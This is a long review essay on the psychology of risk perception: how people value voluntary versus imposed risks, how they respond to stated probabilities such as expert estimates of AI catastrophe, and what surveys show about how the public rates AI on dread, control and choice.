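Jones-Lee and Spackman compare the value of preventing different deaths with that of preventing the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident. Preventing the death of an adult who trespassed to take a shortcut was worth 0.41 times as much, and preventing the death of a drunk passenger who fell from a platform was worth 0.33 times as much. Preventing the blameless passenger's death was therefore worth about 2.4 times as much as preventing the trespasser's and 3 times as much as preventing the drunk passenger's.

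Trespassers choose their risk, but comparisons with similar cases suggest that respondents were mostly reacting to fault. An adult trespasser scored 0.41, while a *child* who trespassed to take a shortcut scored 0.70. Both had decided to cross the line, and the risk was presumably similar, but people held the child less responsible. A passenger who tripped and fell from a platform while behaving responsibly scored 0.86, well above the drunk passenger. These comparisons are weak evidence about ordinary voluntary risks such as skiing, because hardly anyone thinks a careful skier has done anything wrong.

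The home and online surveys gave very similar results, which is reassuring. But in an online survey the same team ran a year later, 240 of the 1,098 people who compared two injuries gave answers implying that an injury that heals within a week without a hospital visit was worse than one requiring a night in hospital and a longer recovery. Jones-Lee and Spackman now have serious doubts about using online surveys for questions like these.

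### How these premiums compare with 1,000

| Comparison | Premium | What differs besides choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most blameworthy and least blameworthy risks, US survey | About 1.1, not reliably different from 1 | The measure is blame, and control is held constant |
| Underground and road deaths | 1.51, later revised to 1.16 | Control, dread, trust in the operator |
| Main-line rail and road deaths | 0.83, then 1.003 after Ladbroke Grove | Control, dread, how safe people think each is |
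| Responsible passenger and adult trespasser | About 2.4 | Fault, breaking the law |
| Starr's voluntary and involuntary activities | About 1,000 | Nearly everything |

British Rail adopted its own premium in 1994. It valued preventing a death at about £715,000 where passengers or workers had a good deal of control, and at £2 million where a risk affected many people who had little or no control over it, or where the risk was already high. The ratio of 2.8 came from the judgment of experienced decision makers, not from the public. The rail industry dropped the higher value in 2003, after the public surveys failed to support it.

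So when people trade lives directly, the typical premium is somewhere between nothing and a factor of 3, and the part due to choice alone may be close to nothing. That doesn't strictly refute Starr, because he compared how much danger people accept for a given benefit, while the surveys asked which deaths are more worth preventing. A mountaineer might accept a 1% chance of dying on a climb, refuse a far smaller risk from a factory, and still think that a climber's life is worth as much as a factory neighbour's. But the surveys do show that it is a mistake to cite the factor of 1,000 as evidence that the public cares 1,000 times as much about deaths from imposed risks.

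The surveys also show that what governments do can be a misleading guide to what people prefer. Subramanian and Cropper cite estimates that breast cancer screening for women over 50 costs between $20,000 and $90,000 for each year of life saved, while a rule on airborne benzene costs about $5 million, or roughly 55 to 250 times as much. They find public preferences a less convincing explanation for this gap than the fact that nobody has to compare the two costs. Taxes pay for many health programmes, and legislators vote on the spending, but the costs of environmental rules are less visible because they fall on companies and their customers. An analyst using Starr's method might instead conclude that Americans care enormously about imposed pollution.

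### Vermont's food labels

On July 1, 2016, Vermont became the first American state to require labels on genetically modified food. The food stayed the same, but shoppers who disliked the technology could now recognize it and buy something else. Of the three complaints about imposed risk, the law addressed the one about having no way to avoid it.

In their 2018 article *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to such food fell by 19% in Vermont after the state required labels, relative to the trend in the rest of the country. Many opponents of labelling had expected labels to act as a warning and frighten people who had never thought about the subject. Kolodinsky and Lusk used surveys of more than 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017, who rated their attitude to the food on a five-point scale. They compared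 Vermont with the rest of the country so that a national shift in opinion would not count as an effect of the law.

This is probably the best real-world evidence that giving people a choice can calm them, and Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that the labels gave consumers a sense of control. But only one state had the law, so the 19% would include the effect of anything else that changed opinion in Vermont at the same time. One obvious candidate is the end of the campaign for labels, since voters hear much less criticism of the food once activists are no longer fighting for a law. The labels may also have made food companies look more honest, or reassured people by showing that they had been eating the food for years without harm.

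Shoppers in Vermont had a real choice that they could act on right away. We can't tell from the study whether opposition would have fallen if the state had only told people about a risk they couldn't avoid, which is closer to what a consent message does.

### A say in where nuclear waste goes

Swedish municipalities have a real choice about hosting a permanent nuclear waste repository, because the law lets them veto one in practically all circumstances. In the 1990s the country's nuclear waste company looked for places willing to consider a repository. Two northern municipalities held referendums, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and both voted no. The company then concentrated on places further south. In 2020 the council of Östhammar, one of the two finalists, voted 38 to 11 to accept the repository.

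The Swedish case is weaker evidence about consent than it seems, though supporters of voluntary siting often contrast it, fairly, with countries where governments imposed a site and then spent decades in court. Östhammar and the other finalist, Oskarshamn, already had nuclear power stations. Residents were familiar with the industry, many had worked in it or knew people who did, and much of the waste was already nearby. Storuman and Malå also had a say and rejected the risk, so a right to decide doesn't reliably make people more accepting. And, as in the American siting efforts, the places that agreed were probably the ones that minded least.

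Laboratory studies of fair procedure avoid this self-selection, though the stakes are tiny. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley asked 179 students to work on a scheduling task with a target set by the experimenter. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target. Others could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest could not speak at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who could not speak.

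People therefore seem to value a hearing for its own sake, even when it gives them no control over the outcome. This suggests that public consultation might make a collective risk more legitimate, but also that companies might hold consultations only for show. However, the students were rating fairness, and the worst they faced was a demanding target, so the result doesn't show whether a hearing without control would matter to people who think their lives are in danger.

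### Is it worse to call something an experiment?

Critics of AI developers sometimes call AI an uncontrolled experiment on the public. The phrase suggests a comparison with medical research, which normally requires the patient's consent. Psychologists have directly studied whether the word "experiment" itself makes people object.

In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects ranging from hospital care to the design of self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that the director would print the checklist on every doctor's badge, and others that the director would hang it on a poster in every procedure room. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to doctors with badges or rooms with posters, and see which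 saved more lives. People tended to find either policy acceptable on its own, but rated the experiment as less appropriate. This pattern appeared in many of the scenarios, even when there was no obvious reason to prefer one policy to the other.

Nobody asked the patients for consent in any version. The director who puts a checklist on every badge imposes a policy just as much as the one who compares badges with posters, so lack of consent can't be the whole difference between the two. Perhaps people think someone should have asked the patients when they read the word "experiment", but expect a hospital to change its routines without consulting patients.

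Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that the result might be an illusion created by averaging. Suppose half of people give badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then gets an average of 4. Now suppose people judge an experiment comparing the two by the policy they like least. Everyone gives the experiment 3, so it scores below both policies even though nobody objects to experiments themselves.

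In a separate set of six studies, researchers asked people to judge changes in company policy, or experiments that tested those changes. When people found every policy acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they disliked the experiment too, but somewhat less than the policy. These studies test fairly directly whether people mind a lack of consent when they have no other complaint, and mostly they didn't. However, the stakes were those of ordinary business, and customers can usually leave a company they dislike.

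Meyer's group then asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment, which removes the averaging problem. In results published in 2020, many participants still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. Some people seem to dislike experiments in themselves, though the number probably depends on the scenario.

On either account, the word "experiment" can make only a limited difference to the worst fears about AI. Hearing that a new chatbot is an experiment on the public might give someone who thinks it is harmless a reason to object. But someone who already believes that the same companies may kill everyone has a much better reason, and calling the chatbot an experiment would add little.

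## How do people respond when a catastrophic risk is stated as a probability?

For a familiar danger such as driving, people can estimate the probability of death from records of past deaths. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI, so a figure like Hubinger's 10% within a decade is one person's judgment.

People who work on AI risk call such a figure P(doom), short for the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. People also define "doom" differently. One person may count only human extinction, while another includes a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilization. So comparing two experts' figures may not show whether they agree about the future.

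### One trip or a lifetime of driving

Even when a probability is based on good data, how people respond to it depends on the period it covers. In the late 1970s Slovic and colleagues wondered why so many Americans refused to wear seat belts. Only about one in every 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident, and one in every 100,000 in a disabling injury, so a driver could reasonably think a belt wasn't worth the trouble for a single trip.

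People make about 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving. If the chance of harm on each trip is p, the chance of being harmed at least once in n trips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a lifetime of driving, this comes to about 1% for a fatal accident and 33% for a disabling injury. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk viewed seat belts and air bags more favourably than people who considered a single trip. The researchers did not know whether this effect would last or whether it would lead people to wear seat belts.

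Stating the risk of death for a single trip can do little to persuade people to take precautions. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites a study in which people learned that their chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt.

If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26% (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 30). The same risk is about one in 36,000 per day. A campaigner could accurately quote the 30-year figure while a company spokesman accurately quoted the daily one.

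The calculation assumes that people face the risk again each year, as drivers do on each trip. An expert might instead think that the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that, if it doesn't, later ones will be safe. In that case, the total risk stays at 10%, however many years follow. A listener who hears only "10%" can't tell which kind of risk the expert means.

### Small changes in wording

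In 1980 Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how deadly various conditions were, using four mathematically equivalent versions of the question. People who estimated the death rate for influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year, and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, which is 6 per 100,000. The first rate is more than 60 times the second. Probably few people in the second group converted their answer to a rate, and 4,800 deaths sounds like a lot.

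People also tend to stay close to the first figure they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, two groups estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. One group first learned that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000, and the other that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were correct, but the group given the lower one gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five.

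A risk can seem larger by one measure and smaller by another. Fischhoff gave people one of two leaflets about an unnamed drug, which was an oral contraceptive. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought users were 5.1 times as likely as non-users to die of blood clots, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought they were 2.5 times as likely. Yet readers of the patients' leaflet put the overall death rate at only one in 40,000, compared with one in 2,000 for the other group. The patients' leaflet included actual death rates, so its readers could see that users' risk was tiny even though it was several times that of non-users.

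The most extreme effect of answer format appears in estimates of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on global catastrophes and also surveyed the public. The public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about a million times lower when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

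In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. A question about percentages may have led people to think of numbers between 1 and 99. The examples may also have made tiny numbers seem normal, and because the question format and the examples changed together, it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, most respondents can't have had a firm probability in mind beforehand. The staff member expected a smaller effect on experts, many of whom had already thought their views through. Another commenter replied that the difference would still be massive even if the experts' estimates fell only ten-thousandfold and the skilled forecasters' only a thousandfold.

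### Shocks, fines and cancer

Someone who feels uneasy about nuclear power will tend to think its risks are high and its benefits low, without calculating either. This shortcut of judging a hazard by how one feels about it is called the affect heuristic. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that nearly all theories of risky choice had left out such feelings and treated decisions as calculations about how likely and how desirable each outcome was.

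People's feelings may respond strongly to an outcome and only weakly to its probability. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He claims that probability affects frightened people much less than standard theory predicts, not that they ignore it altogether.

His main evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment. The experiment carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock for one group, and of a $20 penalty for the other. In each group, some read that the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%.

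In a similar experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half the students read only that it was a cancer risk, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The table gives median payments for the shock and the penalty, and average payments for the cancer risks.

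| Outcome to avoid | Payment at the lower probability | Payment at the higher probability | Increase in probability | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 99 times | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 99 times | 1.4 times |
| Cancer, plain description | $71 | $194 | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Cancer, vivid description | $133 | $241 | 10 times | 1.8 times |

On the standard theory, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. The median person offered $7. People would pay more to avoid a penalty than a shock when either was nearly certain, but much more to avoid the shock when the chance of either was 1%. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar reversal with prizes. People preferred the less emotional prize when it was certain and the more emotional one when it was unlikely.

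However, the shocks were imaginary, and each person saw only one probability. Somebody who had seen 1% and 99% side by side would surely have offered more than $3 extra to avoid the 99% chance. When experimenters later gave real shocks to 37 volunteers, the volunteers weighed probabilities much as people do for imagined losses of money. Part of the original result may therefore come from people imagining the shock rather than feeling it. People can only imagine extinction too, so the same effect may shape how they respond to probabilities of AI catastrophe.

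The cancer experiment is weaker evidence. Payments rose less steeply with risk when the description was vivid, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The clearer finding was that, overall, the students would pay only about twice as much when the risk was ten times higher.

People have trouble telling very small probabilities apart, even when the outcome isn't especially frightening. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same insurance premium whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. The difference between 1% and 99% is much easier to see. If strong feelings make people treat even those two alike, people could also respond similarly to very different estimates of AI risk, many of which fall within that range.

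Fear and willingness to act can also respond differently to the same probability. Sunstein describes a study in which the prices people put on risky investments changed with the probability of a loss, but their level of worry hardly changed. A person might therefore accept that the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from 10% to 1% and want fewer rules, but still be just as frightened.

### Dangers that people round down to zero

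The seat-belt refusers made the opposite mistake, treating a small chance as no chance at all. People do the same in experiments on insurance against unlikely losses. They will pay little or nothing if the probability of a loss is below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) if it is above. They seem to sort situations into safe and unsafe instead of treating danger as a matter of degree.

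This also makes people care much more about cutting a 1% risk to zero than about cutting a 4% risk to 3%, though both cuts are one percentage point. If they feel this way about AI, they might give little credit to a safety measure that halved a 10% chance of extinction, because they would still feel just as unsafe.

Discussing a danger can make it seem more likely. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues give the example of an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by explaining why each way it could leak is improbable. Listeners may conclude that they hadn't realized so many things could go wrong. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, raised a remote risk that new organisms would escape. They soon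 regretted it as the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.

An AI company that tells the public there is "only" a 1% chance of catastrophe could frighten people who had never considered the possibility. Sunstein cites studies in which concern rose even when most of the discussion was reassurance that seemed trustworthy.

Availability and probability neglect have different effects, though they are hard to tell apart in practice. Availability may lead people to overestimate the probability of a disaster because they find it easy to imagine, and better information could correct their estimate. People showing probability neglect may disregard the probability even when they know the correct figure.

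In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein recommends deliberately using availability for dangers that people wrongly ignore, by reminding them of times when things went wrong. In his earlier essay, he advised governments that want to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case instead of giving statistics. The first recommendation is hard to follow when warning about human extinction, because it has never happened. Campaigners can describe an imagined extinction, but that may sound like fiction.

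### When experts give very different numbers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. People who hear both estimates have to decide how to interpret them.

People may give more weight to the higher of two conflicting risk estimates. The economist Kip Viscusi found this when he gave people one estimate from government and another from industry, and it held whichever source gave the higher estimate.

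But people may also disregard both figures. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) warned that people who are used to confident experts may mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for evasion, or decide that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. He thought this had happened with climate change, where the estimates of the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably, yet the public debate sometimes gave the impression that anything was possible. Viscusi's participants were given two estimates and had to answer, but someone watching the news can conclude that nobody knows and stop paying attention.

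Suspicious listeners may also adjust an estimate to account for the speaker's motives. If an employee of an AI company gives the estimate, one listener may raise it, assuming that the company would want to play down the danger. Another may lower it, assuming that the company calls AI dangerous to make it sound powerful. The two could disagree more after hearing the same 10% than they did before.

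More debate doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement about these probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%. The median among superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, was 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

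In *#200*, a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Ezra Karger described a follow-up project that brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work each, they largely understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged.

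Over the next 1,000 years, however, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. These figures cover outcomes besides extinction, such as disasters that kill at least half of humanity, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, a newspaper could accurately report either that the groups were 250 times apart or that they nearly agreed. Karger cautioned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

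There is also good reason to doubt experts' confidence when they rely on judgment. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it.

Very small risk estimates are especially sensitive to mistakes in the analysis. The physicist John Holdren argued in 1976 that a nuclear power station is so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis makes the tiny calculated chance of an accident meaningless. Suppose analysts calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A sceptic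 who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million is therefore claiming to be extremely sure of the reasoning behind that estimate.

### How audiences respond to estimates about AI

There seems to be very little research on how the public responds to numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. An obvious experiment would be to tell some people that the chance is 1% and others that it is 10% or 50%, then compare their reactions. The closest recent study instead measured how people's own estimates changed after an event about the danger.

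Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, surveyed the audience at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

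The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

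The audience found the talk persuasive, as might be expected of people who chose to attend, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. There was no comparison group. Since the audience heard nearly an hour of argument, the results are little evidence of how people would respond to a probability alone.

The answer options could have influenced the estimates too. People chose among seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. Given what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to odds, a scale with options for smaller probabilities might have produced much lower answers. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

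Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. So at least 36% wanted to make it a priority while putting the risk below 40%. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. People can evidently support action without accepting a very high estimate, though agreeing that something is a priority doesn't commit them to doing anything.

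Kestin and Soares compare their audience with the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose estimates on a similar question had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A headline could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers rather different ideas of what researchers think.

### When a number helps

In the 1990s Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with reactions to radon, which usually doesn't. Even when the risk was identical, people saw nuclear waste as much more threatening and were more willing to act against it. According to Sunstein, this gap in reactions was almost as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Showing people how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the gap to the equivalent of about a 2,000-fold difference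 in risk. The researchers concluded that such comparisons can reduce alarm considerably if they come from a trusted, neutral source, but that explanations from a distrusted company that caused the problem may not help much.

A number is therefore most likely to inform people when they trust the speaker, know what period and outcome it covers, and can compare it with something familiar. But Fischhoff notes that companies often use such comparisons to sell a technology, telling people that it is no riskier than something they already do, and that audiences dislike this.

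A probability is more likely to alarm people when it draws attention to a vivid disaster they had not thought about, especially if they are already angry with whoever is responsible. The exact figure may then matter little. People are likely to dismiss a probability when it is too small to seem real, or when experts disagree so widely that any figure looks like a guess. Those who treat safety from imposed risks as a protected value may also ignore the number.

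People pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would give up for a precaution. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to spend money or wait longer to reduce the small risk of an airline disaster, presumably because they would face the expense or delay on every trip. Most people have no such trade-off to make with extinction from AI, since they have no precaution comparable to a seat belt. They can support or oppose a policy, but for many policies they would give the same answer whether the risk was 5% or 20%.

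Fischhoff also found that people often want to know how a dangerous process works rather than to be given a number, partly so that they can follow the public debate and judge the risk for themselves. Someone who doesn't understand why a computer program would kill anybody may get more from an explanation than from learning that an expert puts the chance at 10%.

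## How do people rate AI on dread, control and choice?

Nuclear power did badly on almost every scale that Slovic and his colleagues used, so it was fairly clear how people saw its risks. AI is harder to classify. An office worker may open a chatbot every morning because she likes it, miss out on a job because an employer's software rejected her application, and fear that a future system will kill everyone. If a questionnaire asks her to rate "AI", she has to combine all of these in one answer.

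Several research groups have applied versions of the psychometric method to AI in the past few years. Most kept the scales for risk and benefit but left out the one for choice.

### New and unfamiliar, but not very risky

The study closest to the original method comes from Italy. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 workers, about half of them in IT, rate seven digital threats in April 2025. The workers rated each threat from 1 to 7 for overall risk, then on nine scales much like those of 1978. The researchers averaged five of these scales into a dread score and the other four into an unknown score.

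| Threat | Risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar threat, but its dread score was in the middle and only browsing seemed less risky. This profile is nothing like that of nuclear power. Part of the reason is that the workers read a definition of generative AI that gave ChatGPT and an image generator as examples, so they weren't rating superintelligence. The list also mixes identity theft, which is always harmful, with generative AI and browsing, which only sometimes cause harm.

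Workers who gave AI a higher dread score also tended to think it was riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven threats. The unknown score was almost unrelated to perceived risk (−0.05). Slovic's group had also found that dread mattered more than unfamiliarity.

Carbone and colleagues asked whether people take on each risk voluntarily, but they combined the answers into the dread score and reported no separate result. AI scored 4.39 on dread. If the workers had rated AI 2 for involuntariness, its other four dread ratings would have averaged about 5. If they had rated it 6, the other four would have averaged about 4. So we can't tell from the published figures whether these workers saw AI as a fairly alarming risk they had chosen or a less alarming one that someone had imposed on them.

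The workers were also confident about their own safety, like the drivers who told Svenson they were safer than the median. When they compared their risk from cyber threats with that of others of the same age and IT expertise, on a scale from −2 (much lower) to 2 (much higher), IT workers averaged −1.12 and the rest −0.56. Someone who checks links carefully may have good reason to feel safer from phishing, but no such skill would protect anyone from extinction.

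### What Germans thought of 71 possible futures

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) covered far more uses of AI with far fewer scales. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from being humorous to destroying humanity. They had 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly based in Germany, each rate 15 randomly chosen statements. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally and for society, how useful, and how good or bad it would be. The researchers dropped the ratings of risk to society because they were so similar to those of personal risk. None of the scales measured dread, control or choice.

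Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100% to 100%, with 0 as neutral. The public's average was 35% for risk and −5% for benefit, while the experts' averages were 19% and 15%. The public gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks when judging whether AI was good or bad overall, and the experts gave them about three times as much.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same German public, reports that perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how good or bad the 71 developments seemed. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. The question asked how good or bad each development would be "should it come true", so people had no reason to take its likelihood into account, and the result isn't evidence of probability neglect.

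The statements allow a rough comparison of chosen and imposed uses. The table's second column is an interpretation, because nobody asked the participants about it.

| In ten years, AI... | Can a person avoid it? | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Benefit, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | Usually | 2.3% | −34.5% | 29.4% |
| carries out medical diagnoses | Sometimes | 20.9% | 4.9% | 32.3% |
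| drives cars | As a passenger, but not as a pedestrian | 36.1% | −11.1% | 22.3% |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | Only by finding another employer | 58.0% | 56.3% | −29.7% |
| determines how cities are built | Only by moving away | 14.3% | −5.8% | 19.9% |
| escapes human control | No | 57.2% | 43.9% | −23.8% |
| destroys humanity | No | 42.3% | 30.7% | −29.4% |

The personal helper seemed much less risky to people than the hiring system, as we would expect if people dislike imposed uses of AI. But people also expected the helper to be useful and the hiring system to be useless, so the gap may have little to do with choice. The ratings for city planning are evidence against such a dislike, since residents can hardly opt out of a street layout, yet the public saw less risk in AI planning cities than in AI diagnosing illness.

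The public rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI making decisions about hiring and dismissing staff. If people take likelihood into account when they rate risk, this may be because they considered the staffing system much more likely. But they also rated the staffing system as slightly worse if it happened, at −45.5% compared with −43.4% for humanity's destruction. That is strange, because hardly anyone can really think automated dismissals are worse than extinction.

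Careless answers probably explain some of this. Participants earned about one euro, and the median person finished in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of 75 ratings. Their average score for the extinction statement was −43.4%, compared with −80.8% among the experts. If everyone who read the statement properly gave it the worst possible score and everyone else answered at random, the participants' average would mean that more than half answered at random. The true share is probably lower, since some people may have found the idea too silly to rate seriously. Whatever the cause, a quick rating scale seems a poor way to find out what people think about AI catastrophe.

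One country's ratings may not apply elsewhere either. In a poll by the public relations firm Edelman (2025), 18% of British people aged 55 and over trusted AI, compared with 29% in Germany and 86% in China.

### Advice and decisions

The German public gave AI that decides on medical treatments a risk rating of 45.9%, more than twice its rating for AI that makes diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis can be as deadly as the wrong treatment, but a doctor can still overrule a diagnosis. Americans seem to make a similar distinction. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. People were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work, but largely did not want it to operate without human oversight.

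Human review doesn't give patients more choice, because the hospital still decides whether to use AI and the doctor does the checking. If review reassures patients, they may care more about a responsible person having control than about having it themselves. Gregory and Mendelsohn suspected something similar about technologies run by third parties, though the German and American surveys weren't designed to test it.

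### Questionnaires that take choice for granted

Other studies of AI cite Slovic without asking participants about choice. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey in which participants read about ten AI applications and rated how risky each one was and how willing they would be to adopt it. The second question makes sense for a chatbot, which people can decide to use, but not for hiring software, because the employer decides whether to screen applicants with it.

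In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups based on their survey answers. The most worried group made up 29.1% of the sample. They describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, which is plausible given the theory, but they took this description from earlier work and did not measure it.

The gap may reflect researchers' interests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per publication on average, but studies of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, were almost absent. So researchers have mostly studied whether people would rely on today's AI, and rarely the systems that campaigners say nobody consented to.

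### Do people feel they have any control?

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. When asked how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives, 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said little or none. 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024, and 17% were comfortable with the amount they had.

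"Control" here means something different from control in the psychometric surveys. Slovic's group asked whether people could avoid harm through their own skill, whereas Kennedy and colleagues asked, in effect, whether people could keep AI out of their lives. A programmer might feel able to spot a chatbot's mistakes and still resent finding a chatbot in every program she opens. Neither group asked whether people had a say in collective decisions about AI.

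Many people apparently want to use AI and to have more control over it. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

Edelman's poll comes closest to measuring whether people feel AI is imposed on them. In Britain and the United States, about two in three people who distrusted AI felt it was being forced on them, a finding Edelman reports in a discussion of AI at work. Being forced to use AI may have made them distrust it, but people who already dislike a tool are also most likely to feel forced when their boss tells them to use it.

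Most Americans have little confidence in the institutions that could control AI for them. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Asked about AI's pace, 63% answered "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

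Some of the distrust of government probably reflects who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government's handling of AI fell from 70% to 61%. Among Democrats, it rose by 20 points to 74%.

Distrust of the government and distrust of AI companies may push people's support for AI rules in opposite directions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines support for slowing or banning advanced AI, using the 2023 wave of AIMS, a US survey about AI and morality. People who trusted the government were more likely to support such rules, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Somebody who distrusts both may want the companies restrained but doubt that officials would do it properly.

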